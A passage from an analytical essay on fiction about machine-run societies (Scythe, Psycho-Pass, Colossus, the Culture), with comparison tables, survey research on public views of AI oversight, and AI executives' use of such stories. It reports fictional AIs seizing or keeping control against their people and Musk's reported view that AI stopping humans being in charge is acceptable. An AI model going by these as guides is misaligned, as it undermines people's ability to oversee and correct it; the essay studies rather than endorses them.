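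The Thunderhead stays within the law by silencing itself, but this punishes billions of people, who had no vote on the scythes, for what one faction did. Some were certainly complicit because they flattered scythes and hoped for favours, but refusing to flatter Goddard wouldn't have stopped him.

In GeekMom's *Neal Shusterman* (2018), Shusterman defends the Thunderhead when the interviewer calls it patronizing. He answers that it loves people whatever they do, and that it comes to see that humanity "cannot be coddled if it is ever to grow". This is a sterner kind of paternalism, because the Thunderhead still decides what people need, even though it now decides they need to be left alone rather than looked after.

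Shusterman also told Publishers Weekly that everything the Thunderhead does is by definition the perfect action, because an imperfect AI would have spoiled his premise. That makes the trilogy a one-sided test of its own law. The best reason for limiting a governing machine is that it may be wrong or may change, and Shusterman has ruled out both, so the trilogy can show the limit's drawbacks but not its main benefit.

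The founders of the scythedom left a failsafe in case the scythes became corrupt. Plugged In describes how people of their time hid a place called Nod, in the Marshall Islands, from the Thunderhead and wrote a program to keep it from noticing. The precaution is clever because the Thunderhead can't take over a remedy it can't see, but hardly anyone else knows about it either. Scythe Michael Faraday and a librarian, Munira, have to use old archives to work out where it is while Goddard goes on killing.

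A less drastic remedy would have been to let the Thunderhead testify. It could have shown the other scythes what its cameras saw in Omaha and left the verdict to them. The danger is that nobody would dare to acquit against the evidence of a witness that sees everything and never errs, so the Thunderhead would soon be deciding the verdicts itself. Kasei's officers already defer to the Dominator in this way. Even so, the scythes would have been easier to restrain if they had been required to hear the evidence and explain why they were ignoring it.

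### Where to take a complaint

Citizens under Sibyl have no court. Hourigan (2018) argues in *The symptoms of the just* that surveillance has replaced the courts as the centre of legal power. A man facing a Dominator can try to calm down, which may change the reading, but he can't argue that the reading is wrong or that the threshold shouldn't be 300. His best hope is an officer like Tsunemori. In the 2020 film *Psycho-Pass 3: First Inspector*, Sibyl orders another inspector, Arata Shindo, to kill a dangerous criminal. Shindo refuses, saying that nobody may take away a person's right to atone, and Sibyl, which could have rejected his plea, lets him make an arrest instead.

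Under the Thunderhead, most people can discuss nearly anything with their ruler whenever they like, which is more than any real government offers. They lose this when they become unsavory, just when they are most likely to have something to dispute. The Thunderhead also can't help them on the question of who dies. Someone who kisses a scythe's ring gets a year's immunity, but scythes grant this as a favour. Brahms grants it to a couple who help him up from a heap of rotten cabbage, after considering whether to kill them for having seen him there.

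Terranova tries to do better by giving the people she has chosen several weeks' notice and letting them decide how they will die. One of them, Mr. Hogan, thanks her for the time to prepare, but he has nobody to whom he can appeal her choice.

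## What the stories share and how they changed

People in most stories of machine government can appeal few of the decisions made about them. Mr. Hogan, for example, can't appeal a scythe's choice. The table compares sixteen works and leaves out *Dune*, whose people banned thinking machines thousands of years before the story begins.

| Work | What the machine decides | How it got the power | What people lose | Who can reverse it |
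|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Machine Stops" (1909) | Rooms, births, supplies | Growing convenience | Strength, skills, finally their lives | Nobody; it breaks down |
| "With Folded Hands" (1947) | Anything with a risk in it | Free trials, then takeovers | Nearly all private choice | Nobody; its inventor fails |
| "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) | Production and jobs | Its advice worked | A say in the future | Perhaps only the Machines |
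| *Player Piano* (1952) | Output, prices, who is useful | War took the workers away | Useful work | The managers, if they all agreed |
| "Franchise" (1955) | Who wins elections | Its forecasts kept improving | The vote | Nobody tries |
| *The City and the Stars* (1956) | The city's form, who is awake | Frightened founders wanted a refuge | Curiosity, the world outside | Alvin, with the computer's help |
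| "All the Troubles of the World" (1958) | The economy, whom to watch | It kept people safe | Privacy | Officials dare not; Multivac tries |
| *Vulcan's Hammer* (1960) | All major policy | A world government gave it, after a war | A share in policy | Officials and rebels |
| *Colossus* (1966) | War and peace, then everything | A government gave it missiles to prevent war | All collective control | Nobody on Earth |
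| "The Return of the Archons" (1967) | Thoughts and behaviour | A leader built it after a war | Their own minds | Visitors, with local help |
| "The Apple" (1967) | Weather, work, love | Unknown | Love, children, change | Visitors |
| *This Perfect Day* (1970) | Jobs, spouses, dates of death | The world's founders installed it | Wishes of their own | Wei, or Chip with explosives |
| "The Life and Times of Multivac" (1975) | Births, careers, punishments | It saved the survivors of catastrophes | Important work | Bakst, acting alone |
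| The Culture novels (1987–2012) | How ships and habitats run | Habitats broke away from states | The power to overrule a Mind | Other Minds, at most |
| *Psycho-Pass* (2012–2013) | Careers, who is locked up or killed | It kept order beside a world at war | Trials, practice at choosing | Nobody yet; Sibyl amends itself |
| Arc of a Scythe (2016–2019) | Nearly everything except who dies | It grew out of the computing cloud | Necessary work, control of their ruler | Nobody; it withdraws by choice |

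### Emergencies and conveniences

In seven of the sixteen works, people come to rely on a machine because of war, the fear of war or some other disaster. In six others, they rely on it because it offers a good service. Williamson's humanoids belong in the second group because they offer free trials, though Sledge invented them because of a war on another planet. None of the works shows a machine beginning by conquering people, and even Colossus makes its threats with missiles that a government gave it.

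When people hand over power in an emergency, they have an occasion to set a time limit. The Roman republic appointed dictators for up to six months, but Landru is still in power six thousand years after his emergency. Diaspar's founders come closest to setting a limit, since they arranged for people like Alvin to be born now and then. People who hand over power for convenience have no such occasion, and nobody in "Franchise" had to decide to abolish elections, because each forecast needed only slightly fewer voters than the last.

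### When the machine keeps its promise

Few entries in the table's fourth column are shortages of goods, and only Forster's characters die because their supplies fail. Landru and Vulcan 3 break their promises, but most of the other AIs do roughly what people wanted from them, so the complaint in these stories must be about something other than shortages or broken promises.

*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019) offers a way to describe that complaint. Cave and Dihal surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works and sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear.

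| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
| Gratification: having one's desires fulfilled | Alienation: people no longer needing one another |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: the machine turning on its owners |

The second pair fits stories of machine government best. Underhill has no more work to do, and for the same reason nobody needs him. Even a reliable machine can be frightening, because the better it works, the less need there is for people.

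Cave and Dihal think control connects each hope with its fear. That works well for dominance and uprising, since Colossus is an effective weapon until its owners lose control of it. It works less well for obsolescence. If the people of Homestead took over EPICAC and voted on every production target, the lathes would still run without Rudy Hertz. Even if they voted to give him his job back, he would know that he wasn't needed.

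The four pairs also leave out stagnation. They list what people might want or dread for themselves, and in Diaspar nobody feels the loss.

### Insiders who win

In four of the sixteen works, people who live under a machine end its rule or open up its city. In three of these, they have help from a machine or from the people who run one. Diaspar's computer helps Alvin, Vulcan 2 started the rebel movement that Barris joins, and UniComp's programmers invite Chip to live beside the computer. Bakst comes closest to acting alone, but he still needs Multivac's trust.

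This pattern comes partly from the needs of the plot. A novelist who has made a computer seem invincible needs some exception to let the hero in, and the computer's own trust or foresight is a convenient one. The pattern is therefore poor evidence about whether real people could take back control. It does suggest that these writers found it hard to imagine open, collective resistance succeeding. The rebels of *Player Piano* try something like it and lose in most of the country.

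### The usual history, decade by decade

A common outline of this fiction has five stages. Machines break down in the early stories, plan the economy in the 1950s and control missiles in the 1960s. A benevolent superintelligence appears in Banks's novels in the 1980s, and a system that scores people appears in the 2010s. Each stage has a good example, and the stages follow the technology in the news at the time.

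Several well-known stories don't fit a simple chronological pattern. Campbell's machine of 1935 leaves, rather than breaking down, because it thinks people would be better off without it. Williamson's humanoids, who impose a kindly tyranny, appeared in 1947, before the planning computers of Asimov and Vonnegut and forty years before the first Culture novel. Landru and Vaal date from the same decade as Colossus, but neither is a military computer. The Thunderhead, which is as benevolent as any Mind, appeared four years after Sibyl.

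Scoring people appears in even earlier stories. Managers rank people by test scores in Vonnegut's 1952 novel, and Multivac rates likely crimes in a 1958 story. In *Voice Net* (1970), by the Japanese writer Shin'ichi Hoshi, a computer system runs through the telephone network. According to Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022), in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, the book already includes recommendations and an economy based on ratings, much like today's internet.

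The mood of these stories does not move steadily from hope to fear or back. Aberystwyth University's account of automation in fiction describes a loss of faith in automated utopias since Edward Bellamy's *Looking Backward* (1888). William Morris replied to Bellamy in 1890 with *News from Nowhere*, where machines do the irksome work and people do by hand whatever they enjoy. The Culture novels are a large exception to any general loss of faith.

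The endings changed more clearly than the machines did. Characters destroy the governing machine in five of the sixteen works, all of which appeared between 1960 and 1975. One likely reason is that writers then pictured a computer as one big object in one place, which someone could disable by pulling out a joint or blowing up the cooling system. The Minds have no such weak point, and although Sibyl does, Tsunemori leaves it running. Five cases, two of them from the same television series, can't establish a trend, and a different selection of works might not show this pattern.

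### What larger counts find

Osawa and colleagues tried to choose examples more systematically. Six critics and one author from the association of Japanese science fiction writers helped them pick 115 fictional AIs dating from 1912 to 2019. Two experts rated each AI on qualities such as friendliness, consciousness and connection to a network, and a clustering program grouped those with similar ratings. The four resulting types were human-like characters, unintelligent machines, "buddies" such as talking vehicles, and infrastructure, meaning networked systems that typically manage facilities.

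| Period | AIs in the sample | Infrastructure type | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1912–1945 | 12 | 0 | 0% |
| 1946–1995 | 74 | 14 | 19% |
| 1996–2019 | 29 | 11 | 38% |

The article's text gives different totals for the last two periods, 64 and 37. With those totals and the same numbers of infrastructure AIs, the share would rise only from 22% to 30%. The increase under either set of totals supports the part of the usual history that ties machine government to computer networks.

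The sample is less reliable for dating the start of that type. Its earliest infrastructure AI is the one in *Voice Net*, so Osawa and colleagues conclude that the type mostly followed the development of computers and telecommunications. But Forster's Machine ran the whole world in a 1909 story, and Multivac had a booth in every neighbourhood in one from 1958. The specialists looked for variety and originality and took only the most distinctive AI from each work, which is a sensible way to map the range of fictional AIs but makes dating them risky.

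On a friendliness scale from 0 to 1, infrastructure averaged 0.82, almost the same as the human-like characters (0.84) and well above the buddies (0.56), even though it includes Skynet, the computer that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. The differences weren't statistically significant, but they don't support the idea that the machines running things are usually the hostile ones.

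Films look harsher on AI. Stat Significant's *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies* describes a model that analyzed more than 24,000 Wikipedia plot summaries. When a plot included an AI, the model classed it as a villain about half the time, a share that has stayed level for seventy years. Science fiction as a whole seems to have darkened over the same period. The Pudding (2024) examined the top 200 science fiction films and shows of each decade since the 1950s, ranked by IMDb users' votes. As Laughing Squid's *How the Tone of Science Fiction Has Changed From Positive to Negative* reports, older stories tended to end with a worldwide threat resolved, while recent ones more often show a cruel and unequal world. If both analyses are sound, the fictional worlds have become worse without AI being cast as the villain more often.

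Sorting AIs into friends and foes also misses most of what matters about a governing machine. The humanoids, for example, are devoted to everyone they meet, and a plot summary could fairly call them friends or foes.

### Why quiet success is rare

Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) report a much lower figure in *SciFi-Benchmark*. They had a language model list 824 works and recall the moments when a robot or AI made an important decision. People then judged a sample of the possible choices. The fictional machine's own choice matched their judgement 21.2% of the time.

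This doesn't mean that fictional machines behave badly four-fifths of the time. The list includes 95 science books, and the model worked from memory, so it got some plots wrong, including why Skynet launches its missiles. More importantly, the study looks only at crucial moments. If Multivac ran the world's farms perfectly for fifty years and then tried to kill itself, the data could include only the suicide attempt. Sermanet and colleagues noticed a similar slant in the rules of conduct they generated from these stories, and attributed it to science fiction's interest in conflict.

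This effect could be strong. Suppose writers expected 90 of every 100 machine-run societies to go well, but each failure was twenty times as likely as each success to become a story. There would be 200 stories of failure for every 90 of success, so about 69% of the stories would show an outcome that the writers thought only 10% likely.

Even Banks, who liked the society he invented, mostly wrote about its wars, spies and misfits. A novel about an ordinary day on Masaq' Orbital would give a better idea of life under the Minds, but it would interest few readers.

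### Beyond the English-language canon

Fifteen of the sixteen works in the table first appeared in English, and Asimov wrote four of them. Research often has the same slant. *Time Horizons of Futuristic Fiction* (Wythoff and Leane, 2025) catalogues about 2,500 works set in the future, all in English. *Threat, liberation and relationship* (SocietyByte, 2024) describes Nadine Hammele's study of AI in films, which covers only productions from Europe, North America and Australia. Nearly half of Osawa's sample is Japanese, but only eight of its 115 AIs come from outside Japan and the United States.

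*Imagining AI* (2023), a collection edited by Cave and Dihal, is an attempt to correct this. It came out of a four-year project at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and its 25 chapters cover subjects including Soviet robots, Chilean science fiction and Singapore's "intelligent infrastructure".

Dangerous machines appeared in Chinese fiction long after English-language readers had met them. Wu Yan, who wrote one of the collection's chapters on China, described the early Chinese stories at a 2020 seminar recorded in the Berggruen Institute's *AI Narratives in Contemporary Chinese Science Fictions*. In those stories, robots and "electronic brains" were obedient servants that helped to educate people. Writers began to explore the moral rules such machines would need around 1980, and worries about rebellion or concealed intentions came later. *From Computable Society to Predictive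 Mutual Alienation* traces another group of Chinese stories, about societies organised around prediction, from the late twentieth century to the present.

Ancient philosophy is an uncertain explanation for these differences. Big Think quotes Bing Song, who directs the Berggruen Institute's China Center, as saying that Daoist and Buddhist thought is full of powerful non-human beings that live alongside people, but it also notes that early thinkers in those schools often criticised machines. At the seminar, the novelist Xia Jia denied that there is any essential "Chineseness" and pointed instead to China's particular experience of modernisation. Chen Qiufan, also a novelist, said that a whole generation of Chinese writers had started by imitating Western science fiction. The more recent influence of the British television series *Black Mirror* makes it even harder to isolate a separate tradition.

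The contrast between a West that fears AI and an East that loves it is itself a Western story. *AI Imaginaries in Asia* (Schneider and Yu, 2025) opens with the example of *The Creator* (2023), a film by a British director in which American forces bomb an Asia that shelters intelligent machines. Schneider and Yu would prefer scholars to ask how people in Asia picture their own future with AI.

Some Eastern European writers departed from the pattern even during the Cold War. In the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV*, a supercomputer is meant to help people win wars, like Colossus. According to Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence in fiction*, it stops co-operating because it considers war illogical. Colossus also dislikes war, but responds by taking over.

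The Soviet writer Ilya Varshavsky's "Perpetual Motion" treats AI government as a labour dispute. According to a Bowdoin College course blog, robots win equality from a human council by threatening to strike, then build a lower class of machines to do their old work. The lower machines win equality with the same threat. They then stop serving the humans and teach them to make stone tools and till the soil, so people regain their independence without a rebellion or a rescue.

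## Do these stories change what the public thinks about AI oversight?

Survey respondents who name a fictional AI nearly always choose one from film or television rather than from the work of a writer like Varshavsky. This complicates the familiar claim that science fiction has shaped public opinion about AI. That claim also combines three others: that people know AI through fiction, that those who watch more of it hold different opinions, and that watching it caused those opinions. Each is harder to establish than the one before. Someone can know the *Terminator* films by heart without fearing AI, and people who already fear AI may enjoy the films for that reason.

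### The first thing that comes to mind

For *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues asked a representative sample of 1,936 American adults in March 2020 what first came to mind when they thought about AI. About 11% mentioned science fiction. They named the *Terminator* films most often (35 people), followed by *I, Robot* (15). Far more people (554) mentioned robots in general.

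British respondents mentioned fiction even less. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal report in *Scary Robots* (2019) that 622 people from a representative sample of 1,078 explained AI as they would to a friend. Only 14 of them referred to fiction, but a quarter talked about robots. Cave and colleagues suspect that films are partly responsible, because they so often give AI a body.

People more readily name fiction as a source of their ideas about AI when a survey offers it as an answer. *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 1,222 Americans in the spring of 2020. Of these, 560 said they got information about AI from entertainment, and 572 said they got it from the news. So nearly half of Americans may take some of their ideas about AI from entertainment, though most don't think of it first.

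Americans named Skynet, from the *Terminator* films, more often than any other fictional AI. Skynet tries to exterminate people rather than govern them. Someone who knows only Skynet has had little reason to wonder what people might lose if a machine looked after them.

### Do frequent viewers think differently?

Brewer and colleagues also asked people how often they watched science fiction and whether they supported developing AI, funding AI research, or banning AI. After controlling for politics, education and other factors, they found no significant difference in support between frequent viewers and everyone else. People who had mentioned a fictional AI weren't significantly more hostile either.

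Six months later, the researchers interviewed 1,205 of the same people again to see whose opinions had changed. Science fiction viewing on its own didn't predict a change in either direction, but it did in combination with two other habits, following technology news and discussing technology. For someone who follows technology news nearly every day but hardly ever discusses technology, the published coefficients imply that each step up in viewing, such as from a few times a month to a few times a week, goes with a rise in support of about 0.2 on a five-point scale. For someone who discusses technology nearly every day but ignores the news, each step goes with a fall of about 0.25.

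These are extreme cases, and the combined effect is small. Adding every pairing of the three habits to the model raised the share of variation in opinion it explained from 48.5% to 49.3%.

Nader and colleagues found that people who got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to think AI could take over the world. People who considered fictional AI realistic were slightly more likely to think so than those who considered it unrealistic (24% compared with 19%). With groups of 455 and 175 people, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in five. Nader and colleagues report stronger statistical evidence of a difference, perhaps because their test also included people who were neutral about realism.

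Among respondents who took a side, 83% of those who found fictional AI realistic were optimistic about AI's future, compared with 64% of those who found it unrealistic. Those who found it realistic may have had friendlier characters in mind, since more respondents associated AI in entertainment with helpful robots than with killer ones.

### Experiments with killer robots

Surveys like these can't show whether films change opinions, because people choose what they watch. In an experiment, the researchers decide who sees what. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, published such an experiment in 2018 about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision.

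Researchers writing on the website Good Authority describe asking a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which of several popular films and series they had seen, including some with killer robots. Half were asked this before giving their opinion of autonomous weapons, so that they were reminded of the films, and half were asked afterwards. The reminder made no significant difference overall, and neither did calling the weapons "killer robots". People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder increased their opposition.

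An earlier survey by Carpenter also found that the label made no difference. She concluded that campaigners against the weapons were channelling public concern, "not manufacturing it".

The experiment could have missed a small effect, because with about 500 people in each half, chance alone can produce a gap of around six percentage points. It also tested only the effect of reminding people of the films. If thirty years of *Terminator* films had already made all Americans more afraid, both halves would have been equally afraid, and the reminder might have changed nothing.

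Brewer and colleagues describe another experiment, in which Bingaman and colleagues paired pictures with arguments. Support for AI was highest among people who saw a friendly robot with an argument that AI would bring progress, and lowest among those who saw a menacing AI, such as Skynet, with a warning of catastrophe. A picture from a film seems to strengthen an argument that matches it, at least for the duration of the survey. That would make fiction useful to campaigners even if few people base their opinions on it.

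### Bad futures are easier to picture

Fiction may influence what people can imagine more than what they expect. *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) reports on interviews with 60 students at universities in Budapest, none of them studying science or technology. Half of the interviews took place in 2021–2022, before the rise of generative AI, and half in 2024–2025, after it. The students described a very bad future with AI and a very good one, and said separately what they thought would happen.

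Only 15 of the 60 students liked science fiction, but students commonly used it to describe the bad future. About a third named a film or series at some point and assumed the interviewer would understand. One student's whole answer was "Like the Matrix!" Their descriptions of the good future were short and vague, with better hospitals and schools and more security. Few students believed the films would come true, though many thought milder versions of the same problems might.

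Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap", and worry that people who can't picture a good future will struggle to demand one. Their interviews can't show that films caused the gap. Disaster may be easier to describe whatever people have watched, because it is usually easier to list ways something could go wrong than to explain what makes it go well.

The interviews do agree with the older studies on one point, that people don't simply believe what they see in films. *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a review of English-language research published up to 2025, similarly concludes that the effect of fiction is complex and depends heavily on context.

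### Would people let an AI govern?

*Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (Bischof, 2019) reported that a quarter of Europeans in one survey would rather have AI than politicians make policy decisions.

Young Americans seem even more willing. Rasmussen Reports' *41% of young voters would give artificial intelligence government power* describes a 2025 poll conducted with the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank. Among likely voters aged 18 to 39, 41% supported taking power away from most human lawmakers and letting an advanced AI control the majority of policy decisions, while 49% opposed it and 10% weren't sure. Strong opponents (35%) outnumbered strong supporters (21%). The proposal is close to what the founders of Unity do in *Vulcan's Hammer*. The Christian Post's *Survey* gives the sample as 1,496 people.

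Some commentators told The Washington Times (2025) that the poll didn't show that most young people trust AI, because at least six in ten opposed giving it control of policy, the military or human rights. On policy, 49% were opposed and 10% were undecided, so the claim is roughly true only if the undecided count as opponents. One of the commentators doubted that young voters would accept "Terminator-style autonomous robots", although the policy question hadn't mentioned robots.

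The wording of the question probably affects the answers a great deal. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* warns that AI is a shifting concept and that people's attitudes to it have many sides. Some respondents may have imagined AI as a tireless civil servant and others as a dictator. They could also say yes without giving anything up, unlike Unity's citizens, who had to live under Vulcan 3.

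Comparisons between countries are rough for the same reason. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, cites a survey in which support for AI ranged from 84.5% in India to 43.4% in France. Those figures are for AI in general, and someone could support AI in hospitals without wanting it in parliament.

Britain and Japan offer a closer comparison. *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* reports that people in both countries are open to members of parliament using AI as a tool but strongly resist handing democratic decisions over to it. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) contrasts the aggressive machines of Western fiction with Japanese characters such as Doraemon, a robot cat who is a child's friend. That resistance is also strong in Japan suggests that people can be fond of friendly fictional robots without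 wanting machines to govern them.

### Who gets the last word?

Many people who accept help from AI still want a human to make the decision. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 34% of respondents would let AI assist with hiring but not make the final decision, and 26% said the same about parole. About three-quarters wanted employers to tell people when AI was evaluating them.

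Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans to suppose that an AI had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Even then, 81% wanted both an AI and a human to read theirs, 14% wanted only a human, and 3% wanted only the AI. Fictional machines usually win people over by outperforming humans, but very few respondents thought greater accuracy was a good enough reason to leave the human out.

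But the poll leaves open what should happen when the doctor and the AI disagree. If the doctor always overrules the AI, the two together are only as accurate as she is alone, and if she always defers to it, they are only as accurate as the AI and her final say has no effect. They can be more accurate together than either is alone only if she can often tell when the AI is wrong, and she may lose that skill if she rarely reads scans without it.

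Asimov's regional officials in "The Evitable Conflict" can ignore the Machines but can't check their work. If a pollster asked them whether humans had the last word, they would probably say yes. Surveys can show that people want human oversight much more easily than they can show whether the oversight people have in mind would work.

### Other explanations for the same opinions

People may form their opinions of AI by using it. According to the University of Delaware, 63% of Americans who used voice assistants such as Siri supported developing AI in a 2020 survey, compared with 51% of those who didn't. Using the assistants may have reassured people, or those who already liked AI may have been more likely to use them. But *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* reports that American views of the field didn't improve between 2024 and 2025, even though more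 people were using AI.

Brewer and colleagues found that people who followed technology news nearly every day became more favourable to AI over the six months than people who rarely followed it, by about 0.3 on the five-point scale. News stories from that period presented AI as progress more often than as a danger (55% against 33%). Even so, when people described AI in their own words, they mentioned dangers more often than progress. The news evidently wasn't their only source of ideas about AI, and fiction may have been another.

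Trust in government makes polls about AI rule harder to interpret. Biały and colleagues report that people who distrust their institutions also tend to distrust AI. In Taiwan, for example, people with more confidence in government and companies were more accepting of AI. *Beyond the machine* cites similar findings about knowledge. In one study, people who felt better informed supported AI more, particularly when a familiar or local institution was using it.

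But a voter who despises politicians might choose an AI over them without much liking either. Some of the 41% in the Rasmussen poll may, like the founders of Unity, have feared human rulers more than a computer. If so, their answers reflect their views of lawmakers more than their views of AI. A follow-up question could help separate the two by asking whether they would still choose the AI over lawmakers they trusted.

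### Do stories about ruling machines mislead people?

Critics argue that these stories make people look for the wrong danger. Someone watching for a single computer that seizes power may not notice the company whose software rejects job applicants, or the many ordinary systems that together determine who gets a loan or a flat.

The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) makes a version of this argument. It grew out of four workshops with more than 150 experts, organised with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The Royal Society warns that false fears can distract the public from existing problems, such as biased decisions and the loss of privacy, and may lead governments to regulate the wrong things. However, some participants thought that fear of nuclear disaster had helped the nuclear industry to take safety seriously. These are informed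 opinions about the effects of stories, and the workshops did not test them on audiences.

People who warn about AI have complained about the films too. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on the dangers of AI and other technologies. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, its representative Emilia Javorsky recalls that when the group started talking about AI risk, every article about its work "had a Terminator in it".

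Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, apply a similar criticism to three manifestos: one that warns of human extinction, one that calls for faster development, and one that focuses on people AI already harms. They argue that the movements behind all three treat the future as more settled than it is, which leaves governments with fewer policies that seem worth discussing.

The surveys give only limited support to the idea that fiction distracts people from ordinary problems. When Nader and colleagues asked what AI could do, 624 people said it could replace human jobs and 532 said it could run surveillance on people, while only 228 said it could take over the world. In Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026), 62.7% of the 1,000 adults surveyed also agreed that AI mainly benefits wealthy investors and big corporations.

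One of Nader and colleagues' results does fit the critics' argument. Of the people who considered fictional AI realistic, 45% said AI could run surveillance, compared with 59% of those who considered it unrealistic. The gap over jobs was similar. Films may have drawn the first group's attention away from these problems. Another explanation is that people who know more about real AI may be more likely both to recognise surveillance and to find the films unrealistic.

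The criticism also fits the best-known films better than the books. Williamson's humanoids spread through ordinary commerce, private companies own the machines in *Player Piano*, and a man turns out to control Levin's UniComp. Readers of these books might be quicker than most people to ask who owns a system and what its owner wants.

Defenders can also reply that the stories teach people to notice gradual dependence, which is hard to see while living through it. In Cave and colleagues' British survey, 51% of people were concerned that we might become over-reliant on machines, which would replace the need for humans in jobs and relationships. This was the most widely recognised of the eight statements about AI in the survey, and about 55% had heard it before. Fewer people had heard that computers might become more powerful than us (44%), and slightly fewer were concerned about it (45%).

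Another statement was that AI might make daily life easier by doing more tasks for us, and more respondents were excited by this (29%) than concerned (13%). The British sample therefore tended to welcome the convenience but fear becoming dependent on it, and "The Machine Stops" shows how convenience can lead to dependence. But Cave and colleagues asked only whether people had come across each idea in the media or in conversation, so the worry could have come from news coverage or everyday experience rather than fiction.

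One of the students in Budapest did use fiction to explain dependence. She feared that robots and AI would do everything for people, who would no longer be useful and would sit at home all day "like in WALL-E", an animated film about humans whose machines have left them almost unable to walk. The film gave her a quick way to describe the problem, but it would be harder to recognise in her own life, because dependence would grow through one small convenience after another.

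Researchers could test this by giving half of a group "The Machine Stops" and the other half a story of similar length about something else. A few months later, they could ask everyone whether a hospital with an excellent scheduling system should still pay staff who know how to work without it. That question would test the claim about dependence more directly than asking whether people fear AI, since a reader could learn Forster's lesson and still like machines.

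Stories like Forster's could also discourage readers who conclude that nobody can stop the process. Verasight found that 78.4% of Americans already think they have little or no say in how companies and governments develop and regulate AI. In the British survey, 61.8% disagreed that they could influence AI's future, and one person wrote that AI was "out of the bottle now".

Cave and colleagues found no sign that the stories caused this feeling, however, since it was unrelated to which of the eight ideas people had heard before. Many respondents, including one who wrote "Who is going to ask me?", said they felt this way because nobody wanted their opinion.

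## How AI company leaders and their critics use these stories

The heads of AI companies have far more influence over AI than the people in that British survey thought they themselves had. Several have said which stories they admire, most often Banks's Culture novels. An admiring remark rarely shows whether a novel changed what an executive thinks or does, whether he is using it as shorthand for something he already believed, or whether he is citing it to make his decisions look wise or inevitable.

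### Musk's utopia

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket and AI company SpaceX, has said the most about these stories. In June 2018 he called himself "a utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks", as Tobias Carroll recalls in Literary Hub's *Elon Musk Just Doesn't Understand the Sci-Fi Visions of Iain M. Banks* (2025). SpaceX's rockets land at sea on floating platforms, two of which, *Just Read the Instructions* and *Of Course I Still Love You*, share their names with ships in Banks's *The Player of Games*. Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, add that Musk registered the office that manages his fortune as "Excession". The names show that he likes the books, but they don't affect how the platforms work.

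According to *The Economist*'s *Elon Musk's vision of the future*, Musk predicted in a July 2026 interview with the magazine that AI may surpass the sum of human intelligence within five years, and that within ten, robots will help create so much abundance that money becomes meaningless. He thinks AI will eventually control almost everything. *Il Foglio*'s *Elon Musk's version* (2026), a summary that the Italian newspaper wrote with AI, reports that he expects that humans will no longer be in charge, since chimpanzees could hardly lead a civilisation more intelligent than themselves. Work would become a hobby, like growing tomatoes when the supermarket sells them. Even if a button could stop AI, he doubts that anyone should press it, because he thinks abundance is the most likely result.

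The historian Niall Ferguson, writing in The Free Press in August 2026, reports that Musk credited Banks with his ideas about the impact of AI. The article's headline is that Musk's favourite prophet was wrong, though Ferguson tells readers they "absolutely must" read the Culture novels. Musk's acknowledgement is the best evidence that any of these stories has influenced the leader of an AI company. But it concerns what he believes will happen, and he might have built the same companies without reading Banks. The Economist points out that choosing to be optimistic suits his interests, since he sells both AI and robots. He may therefore use the Culture to justify his views as well as drawing on it for ideas.

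Musk's ideas about free goods and optional work are close to Banks's, but his politics are different. Banks wanted ordinary citizens to help set the goals of a planned economy, and his Culture tries to keep power away from people who want it. Musk holds more than 80% of the votes in SpaceX and defends this as a way to keep the company working towards a colony on Mars. Carroll uses the television critic Emily Nussbaum's phrase "bad fans" for admirers like Musk.

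### What Amodei took from *The Player of Games*

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, compares the Culture's principles with his own in "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024), an essay on how powerful AI could improve the world. Boucher and McAvan quote his conclusion that "the Culture's values are a winning strategy". He is referring to Gurgeh's victory over the Emperor of Azad, which suggests that generous values might win anywhere if they can win at a game that a ruthless society designed to reward ruthlessness.

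A novel can't show that the Culture's values would win, because Banks decided who won. The Player of Games is also an awkward example for someone who favours democratic control of AI. Gurgeh is blackmailed into going to Azad and doesn't know that his playing is meant to bring down an empire. A reader could just as well conclude that the Culture wins because its Minds make the important decisions in secret. Amodei draws on the Culture's values without recommending its government, but the two are harder to separate in Banks's plot.

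A later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), begins with a scene from the film of Carl Sagan's *Contact* in which an astronomer says that if she could ask aliens one question, it would be how they survived their "technological adolescence" without destroying themselves. The scene is shorthand for a danger Amodei could have described without aliens. A few paragraphs later he complains that some of the least sensible people warning about AI used language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction". This doesn't quite contradict his own use of *Contact*, because he uses the scene to introduce his argument, not as evidence for it.

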